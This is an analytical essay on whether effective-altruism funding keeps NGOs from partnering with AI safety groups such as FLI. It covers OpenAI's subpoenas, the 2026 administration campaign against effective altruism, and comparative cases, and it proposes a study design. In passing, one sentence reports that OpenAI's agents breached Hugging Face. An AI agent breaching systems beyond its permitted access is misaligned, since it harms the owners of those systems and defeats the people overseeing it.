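Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said that insurance brokers refused to cover the organisation after the press reported on the subpoena, according to Futurism. He wrote that "making them uninsurable" was one way to constrain a group's speech. Only Johnston's account supports the claim that brokers refused, but it is plausible because insurers consider how likely a client is to face legal costs, whether or not the client deserves them.

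The subpoenas could also expose the recipients' partners. Johnston said that complying would in effect have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee with whom his group had discussed the restructuring. OpenAI could therefore have obtained an NGO's emails by subpoenaing one of its allies. In its subpoena to Encode, OpenAI also treated contact with FLI as a matter to investigate. An NGO's lawyer could reasonably count both risks against a joint campaign, whatever the lawyer thought of FLI's donors.

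The subpoenas hurt OpenAI too. A magistrate judge criticised how the company sought evidence for the Musk case, and Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the treatment of Calvin "doesn't seem great". He added that saying so might put his career at risk.

### The September 2026 campaign

The Trump administration turned on effective altruism after a week of unusually prominent warnings about AI. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X that has had more than 173 million views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for slower development. On 14 September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

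The Pentagon attacked effective altruism on X, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks repeated his charge about the Doomer Industrial Complex. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in memes. eNCA reports that a White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", probably a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult".

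The administration's stated reason was competition with China, which it feared would overtake the United States if AI development slowed. Forlini also cites a concern that a slowdown would sink the stock market. These slogans contained no new evidence about who funds whom. The best-documented financial tie in Scribner's article is Open Philanthropy's reported $30 million donation in 2017 to OpenAI, which is not a campaign for stricter regulation.

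A longer attack, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), appeared on 21 September. It compares AI safety experts to the disinformation researchers whom it accuses of building a "censorship industry". Its main target is METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It objects that METR's chief executive has advocated open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. The complaint about RAND has nothing to do with EA donors, and it shows that hostile writers could still attack the finances of a think tank that replaced its EA grants with public money.

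Officials' views on AI were less settled than the slogans implied. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris, but Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials reconsidering after a powerful new model appeared. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a month after the Pentagon's post, a new federal task force on AI commissioned a report on the risks of losing control of AI models and asked Michael to set up a system for reporting incidents. Michael was willing to work on the risk while condemning effective altruism, the movement best known for worrying about it.

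### Two investigations with opposite suspects

Johnston (2026) suspected that the AI industry was behind much of the September backlash. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published by the Midas Project's outlet Model Republic, he used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated before, and each spiked just after Coxon resigned.

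Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or organisations with a stake in the outcome, including the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Leading the Future, a political group that the firm helps to fund. But Johnston also found that commentators with no known industry ties posted heavily, as did a few on the left who dismissed fears about AI as industry hype. He acknowledged that "a large number of well-funded groups" promote concern about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

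Johnston's analysis shows that interested parties amplified the attacks. It is less convincing as proof of a coordinated campaign, because a viral resignation would produce a sudden burst of criticism even without planning. He also searched for accounts spreading the criticism, so his sample can't show how much of the wider public reaction came from the industry. He has an interest in the answer, since his organisation campaigns against AI companies and one of them had subpoenaed him.

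Model Republic later found stronger evidence of payment. Its *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (November 2026) identifies more than 80 influencers who were probably paid to promote articles that favoured the AI industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts carried no disclosure, but one was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The label is good evidence that this post was paid for, but payment for the others remains an inference.

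*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. It appeared in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. The non-profits Encode and Guidelight AI Standards helped to organise the letter, and Wang traces both organisations to EA through grants, jobs and political donations.

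Readers can check many of Wang's facts because he links to public records, but some of the ties are weak. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. Longview had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, which closed in 2022. The other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. Adler also gave money to a political committee that Anthropic largely funds, though indirectly.

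Even if every tie were strong, the ties would show only that the organisers knew one another and shared donors. To establish premeditation, Wang would need evidence of a plan that predated the events, and the most important event was an accident that OpenAI itself disclosed. People who already worried about AI would naturally respond to it within a week. Johnston's inference from timing has the same weakness. An NGO deciding whether to work with Encode would learn more from Wang's list of funders than from his conclusion about premeditation.

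### How partners responded

Unions and consumer groups signed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration, released in March 2026, even though the subpoenas and Sacks's November accusation were already public. Ekō, which had itself been subpoenaed, then campaigned for the declaration. Fairplay issued its joint statement with Encode in February, about four months after Calvin's story spread widely. More timid organisations may have stayed away without saying so, but some groups were still willing to work with subpoena recipients.

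The effect of the September campaign is harder to judge. The unions and consumer groups on the declaration's May list had signed months earlier, and Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, before the attacks began, so none of these endorsements can be a reaction to them. It is also unclear whether any progressive organisation has since left a partnership.

The attacks plausibly made it easier for the left to associate with effective altruists. Most effective altruists are left-leaning, and critics attacked them for being "woke", favouring open borders and resisting the military. Few members of a human rights organisation would be embarrassed by an ally with that reputation. The jibe about shrimp and families would do more damage among social conservatives, and the Institute for Family Studies was one of the declaration's early backers. The Dossier, in its attack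 on Humans First, also urged conservatives to keep their distance. Forlini reports a worry that the campaign could break up an emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. The conservative half of FLI's coalition has more reason than the progressive half to fear a White House memo.

Hostility from Trump did not end suspicion on the left. On 18 September, in the middle of the campaign, the progressive journalist Judd Legum questioned in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* whether AI executives' calls for safety were sincere. Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing its own work. The New Republic and Jacobin published their attacks on EA in the following two months. All three distrusted money and power in the technology industry, and an insult from the Pentagon gave them no reason to change their minds.

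Public concern about AI seems to have grown despite the campaign. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Johnston cites a finding by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that the issue gained more prominence with the public in one week than in the previous year. Coxon's resignation and the attacks on EA came within days of each other, so the polls can't separate their effects. The polls also asked about AI, not about EA or its donors. A union could therefore assume that many of its members feared AI, but not know how they would feel about a letter organised by an EA-funded group.

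The attackers received less support from political donors than they might have expected. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that Leading the Future, which started in 2025 with more than $100 million, had disclosed no new donations for the third quarter of 2026, while committees that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. That may reassure a candidate who wants to support regulation, but an NGO with federal grants has a different worry, because the administration that attacked effective altruists also controls those grants.

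## Separating the effect of funding from other causes

An NGO may stay away from an AI safety group because it objects to the group's donors, subject or other allies, or because the group never contacted it. The best way to separate these reasons with existing evidence is to compare cases where one factor changes and the others stay roughly the same.

| What changes | What stays roughly the same | What a funding barrier predicts |
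|---|---|---|
| The issue: autonomous weapons or superintelligence | The AI safety group, FLI | NGOs avoid FLI on both issues |
| The sponsor: FLI or two progressive politicians | The demand, a ban on superintelligence | NGOs missing from FLI's list back the politicians' ban |
| The AI safety group's donors | The aim, regulation of advanced AI | Groups with Coefficient Giving money find fewer partners |
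| The date: before or after November 2022 | The kinds of organisation involved | Cooperation falls after FTX fails |

### FLI and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of NGOs that wants a treaty to prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. It formed in October 2012, before FLI existed. Human Rights Watch co-founded it and employed its first coordinator, Mary Wareham. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 301 member organisations in 76 countries, and both Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International sit on its nine-member steering committee.

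In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. A week later, Peter Asaro, now vice-chair of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, opened his Scientific American article *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* with that letter. In *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Germany's Informal Event* (Wareham, 2017), the campaign's coordinator drew governments' attention to a different open letter, signed by Elon Musk and other technology company leaders, that FLI hosted on its website.

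The two organisations came closest that November, when the campaign held a briefing at the United Nations in Geneva. The computer scientist Stuart Russell screened *Slaughterbots*, FLI's short film about cheap killer drones, and a speaker from Amnesty also appeared. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018) credits the film with a central part in two weeks of press coverage. The next year, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an FLI pledge to have nothing to do with such weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021) lists the pledge among the year's highlights. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* include the campaign's New Zealand branch and the United Nations Association of the UK (UNA-UK). UNA-UK promoted the pledge to its supporters and, in the same publication, described itself as an active member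 of the campaign.

It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ever formally joined Stop Killer Robots. FLI had no seat on the campaign's steering committee in 2018 or 2025, and *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its description of its work on the issue, does not mention membership. Joining would have been easy, because the campaign charges no fee and admits any NGO that endorses its call for a treaty and accepts a membership agreement and code of conduct. It lists no conditions about an applicant's donors.

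The funding links are better documented. In 2015 FLI chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, now Coefficient Giving (Future of Life Institute, 2015). One winner was Heather Roff of the University of Denver, for a project with Article 36, a British NGO on the campaign's steering committee. The project was to develop the idea of "meaningful human control" over weapons, which is central to the treaty the campaign wants. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* announced the award and mentioned Musk's gift. The grant went to Roff, and it is not known how much of it, if any, reached Article 36. Even so, a leading member of the campaign was willing to be publicly associated with money from Musk and from EA's largest funder.

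There is no evidence that FLI funded the campaign itself. The campaign's report for 2018 lists the Oak Foundation, the Network for Social Change and the Austrian government as supporters. It also says that anonymous individuals who gave through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation enabled the campaign to raise its $1.2 million budget for 2019. In 2025, most of the campaign's money still came through that foundation. The anonymous givers could have included an FLI donor, but nothing suggests that they did.

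Human Rights Watch and Amnesty did not avoid FLI on weapons, as they would have if its funding were a barrier. But the two campaigns differed in more than their issue. FLI's main donor in 2015 was Musk, whose reputation among progressives was much better then than it is now, and since 2021 it has been Vitalik Buterin. Human Rights Watch and its allies also set the demands on weapons, with FLI contributing a film and the signatures of famous scientists, whereas on superintelligence FLI wrote the demands and asked NGOs to sign. An organisation could accept FLI as a helper but not as a leader, regardless of who funded FLI.

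The organisations' mandates explain the difference more simply. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would violate specific rights, and that human rights law covers them in policing as well as in war. Its lawyers can apply that law to a machine that chooses whom to shoot, but for superintelligence they have no comparable record of abuses to work from. But mandates can change, and in 2025 Stop Killer Robots extended its own to AI systems that recommend targets to soldiers. It now also examines how armed forces obtain and use personal data, which brings its work closer to that of digital rights groups than to FLI's call for a ban.

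### The same ban from a different sponsor

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 let NGOs support a ban on superintelligence without associating with FLI or its donors. If those donors had been the obstacle, some of the organisations missing from FLI's list should have backed the bill. None of the large human rights or digital rights organisations appears to have done so. The petition from Food & Water Watch is the only known campaign for the bill by an established progressive NGO.

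FLI meanwhile kept adding supporters. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* now lists 313 organisations. Many of them are tiny, but this is still far more institutional support than the politicians' bill is known to have.

This result is the opposite of what we would expect if funding were a barrier, but the two sponsors asked for very different things. Signing the declaration means agreeing with the spirit of 33 principles, while the bill would impose a permanent ban and long prison sentences. The declaration has been open for nine months and the bill for three. American charities may spend only limited amounts on lobbying, and money spent urging people to support a named bill usually counts towards the limit. FLI also employs staff to recruit signatories. Any of these could explain why the bill has few organisational supporters.

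The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence is closer to the bill because it concerns only a ban. FLI counts 134,015 signatures on it, but the statement's prominent supporters signed as individuals. The big human rights organisations therefore seem to have stayed away from two proposals for a ban with different sponsors and funders. Both proposals were about superintelligence, so doubt about the subject, or a belief that it is someone else's job, explains their absence better than distrust of donors does.

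Food & Water Watch could be an exception, but there is no sign that FLI invited it to work together, let alone that it refused. If it had refused and then campaigned for the politicians' ban, that would fit a funding barrier well.

### Groups with and without Coefficient's money

The two Californian bills offer a rough test of whether Coefficient's grants put partners off. The Economic Security Project's affiliate sponsored SB 1047 with the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a major recipient of Coefficient's money, and sponsored SB 53 without it, so the grants do not seem to have deterred the affiliate. But SB 53 was a milder bill, and a group that chose to work with the center is a poor guide to those that never did.

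FLI's record, however, is consistent with a funding barrier. It has received very little from Coefficient and has many more institutional partners than the Center for AI Safety. But the two organisations have also asked for different things. Much of the center's work is research, and its best-known statement dealt only with extinction risk, while FLI's declaration also covers jobs, children and monopolies.

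PauseAI appears to rely largely on small donations, yet it has no known alliance with an established NGO as close as the one behind SB 1047. If effective altruism funding deters partners, PauseAI should find them more easily than the other groups do. Its street protests and demand for a halt may put off cautious organisations that would not care how it is funded. With so few groups to compare, one good organiser or one unpopular tactic could outweigh any effect of funding. The groups are also hard to classify, because one without a published Coefficient grant may still have received Coefficient money through an intermediary.

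### Before and after November 2022

Cooperation seems to have grown after FTX collapsed in November 2022, which suggests that the collapse did not frighten partners away. In early 2024 FLI issued an open letter about existential threats with The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. That September the Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945, accepted $1.5 million from FLI for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity and other areas of risk (*FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). SB 1047 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration also came after the collapse.

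However, FLI's known allies included human rights and disarmament organisations before 2022, but afterwards they were mostly unions, consumer groups and policy institutes. Someone who believes in a lasting FTX effect could also point to the lack of any recorded joint event between FLI and the weapons campaign since the collapse.

The distance may predate the FTX scandal. Future of Life Institute's *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022) dates from October 2022, the month before FTX failed. It describes a consultation on AI and peace that FLI held under a United Nations programme, a speech at the invitation of Austria's foreign minister, and attendance at the Geneva weapons talks. It doesn't mention the campaign. The summary is only a paragraph long, so the omission may mean little, but it doesn't support the idea that FTX ended a close partnership.

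Comparing partnerships before and after FTX's bankruptcy is even less reliable, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the filing. Effective altruism had its biggest scandal just as AI became a subject that every NGO had to think about. The new interest in AI would have increased cooperation even if the scandal reduced it. The record therefore rules out a general collapse in partnerships, but the scandal could still have prevented some while the total grew.

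### Signing beside Steve Bannon

The website for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) declaration shows Steve Bannon's name at the top, beside Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Many human rights organisations would find Bannon harder to explain to their members than a cryptocurrency endowment, because members recognise his name. Five days after publishing the declaration, FLI announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with it on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI. The ACLU has fought several of DeSantis's laws in court.

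An NGO that objects to appearing alongside right-wing signatories would be expected to refuse the declaration but join similar efforts without them. EPIC, AI Now and DAIR did this when they joined the People's AI Action Plan, but a funding barrier could also explain their choices. FLI's list includes both right-wing signatories and ties to the disputed funding, so the lists don't show which of the two mattered, or whether either did.

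Bannon's involvement does not explain the other big absences so easily. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined neither coalition, and none of them is known to have supported the Sanders and Casar bill, which progressives wrote. Public Citizen, UltraViolet and Progressive Democrats of America signed despite having strong political reasons to avoid Bannon. Mary Robinson signed the earlier superintelligence statement, which Bannon also supported.

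A wary partner can also sign and put its reservations in writing. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own statement to the declaration's website. In it, the Institute supports "the spirit" of the principles and repeats the five headings, then says that work is essential to human dignity, warns against accepting AI adoption as inevitable, and lists eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. The statement contains no complaint about FLI's donors or the other signatories, and it omits superintelligence. It is one of the few public records of what an established partner wanted to change, and all the changes concern workers.

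### Who knows whom

People usually join campaigns run by people they know, and AI safety funders seem to know few people in mainstream philanthropy. A census posted on the Effective Altruism Forum used LinkedIn profiles and official biographies to examine the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders, including Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy), Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

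Nobody in the census had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. One person had run fundraising at mainstream organisations for a decade. Three had worked for a few years at mainstream non-profits, and two others had briefly held unrelated jobs at charities. Everyone else had either made grants only within effective altruism, never made grants before, or worked on other causes.

The person who compiled the census had led an AI policy group that depended on such funders, and wanted them to adopt written scoring criteria. That is a reason for caution, although the five funders saw a draft and their corrections did not change the main finding. The census also measured work experience rather than friendships, and a grantmaker who has never worked at the Ford Foundation may still know people there. Funders also do not usually send the partnership invitations. FLI, for example, has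 its own outreach staff.

Lack of contact is therefore a plausible alternative to the funding explanation, but the two can overlap. If donors hire from their own movement and fund people they already know, their grantees will know few people at Amnesty or EPIC. The funding would then reduce partnerships even if no NGO objected to it. An AI safety group could fix that by hiring people who have worked at established NGOs, without giving up its donors.

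### What research on coalitions suggests

In a 2017 review of decades of research on why social movement organisations join forces, the sociologists Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos identified five factors: social ties, suitable organisational structures, shared ideology and identity, the political environment, and resources. Political scientists who study lobbying emphasise what each group stands to gain or lose. Marie Hojnacki's 1997 study of American interest groups, for example, found that they were more likely to form alliances when they faced strong opponents.

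This research mainly describes money as helping coalitions form, because it pays for meetings, travel and staff. For example, the weapons campaign gave small grants to 69 projects in 34 countries from April 2018 to March 2019. Its membership rose from 68 NGOs in January 2017 to 100 at the end of 2018. The campaign credits the grants with this growth, though some of the new members must have joined before the grants began. NGOs also joined even though the campaign was raising much of its money from anonymous donors at the time.

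The source of a partner's money gets much less attention in studies of coalitions than shared aims and personal ties do. This suggests that it usually matters less, and the unions that signed FLI's declaration fit this pattern. But researchers may have rarely asked about it. Most coalitions in these studies also did not involve a movement whose most famous donor was in prison for fraud, so the findings are only a starting point for judging whether effective altruism funding is a barrier.

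### A study that could settle it

Research on the divide between AI ethics and AI safety has not isolated the effect of funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that different funding sources may make it hard to bring the two communities together, but they explicitly set the question aside. They analyzed published papers, and they say that assessing such institutional divides would take anthropological and sociological fieldwork. They also studied researchers, whose reasons for ignoring each other's papers may differ from an NGO director's reasons for declining to work with an AI safety group.

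An experiment could measure the effect of funding directly. Researchers would show NGO directors an invitation to join a campaign and randomly vary three details:

- the main funder, which could be Coefficient Giving, a cryptocurrency endowment, the Ford Foundation or many small donors;
- the subject, either autonomous weapons or superintelligence;
- the other signatories, with or without a figure such as Bannon.

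Directors would then say whether they would sign, campaign jointly, join a standing coalition or accept a grant. If the invitations were otherwise identical and directors were less willing when Coefficient was paying than when Ford was, the funder would be the cause. The researchers could also see whether the effect grew with the level of commitment. Some directors may not know that Coefficient has ties to effective altruism, so the researchers should mention those ties in half of the Coefficient invitations. Comparing the two halves would show how much the effective altruism label matters.

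The main difficulty is finding enough organisations. Suppose 30% of directors would sign if Ford were the funder and 20% if Coefficient were. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 290 organisations for each version of the invitation. Even if all 301 members of Stop Killer Robots took part, half seeing each version, the study could reliably detect only a drop from 30% to about 16% or lower. Showing each director several invitations would help, but the answers would still be hypothetical, and some directors might overstate how much a donor's ethics would affect their response to a real invitation.

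Interviews would show what happened in real cases, which an experiment can't. Interviewers should start with people at the organisations that sent staff to New Orleans but did not sign, including the ACLU, EPIC and the Roosevelt Institute. They should also interview the conservative Heritage Foundation, since its reasons would show what else keeps an organisation from signing. They should ask how the decision was made before mentioning money, since asking about billionaires first would encourage people to give them as the reason. They should promise anonymity and ask to see emails from the time, which would show whether anyone raised the donors before the decision or only afterwards. They should also interview organisations that signed, some of which may have discussed the same donors and gone ahead anyway.

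FLI could make such a study much easier by confidentially giving researchers a list of every organisation it invited, with the date of each invitation and the reply. Researchers could then tell which organisations refused and which were never invited.
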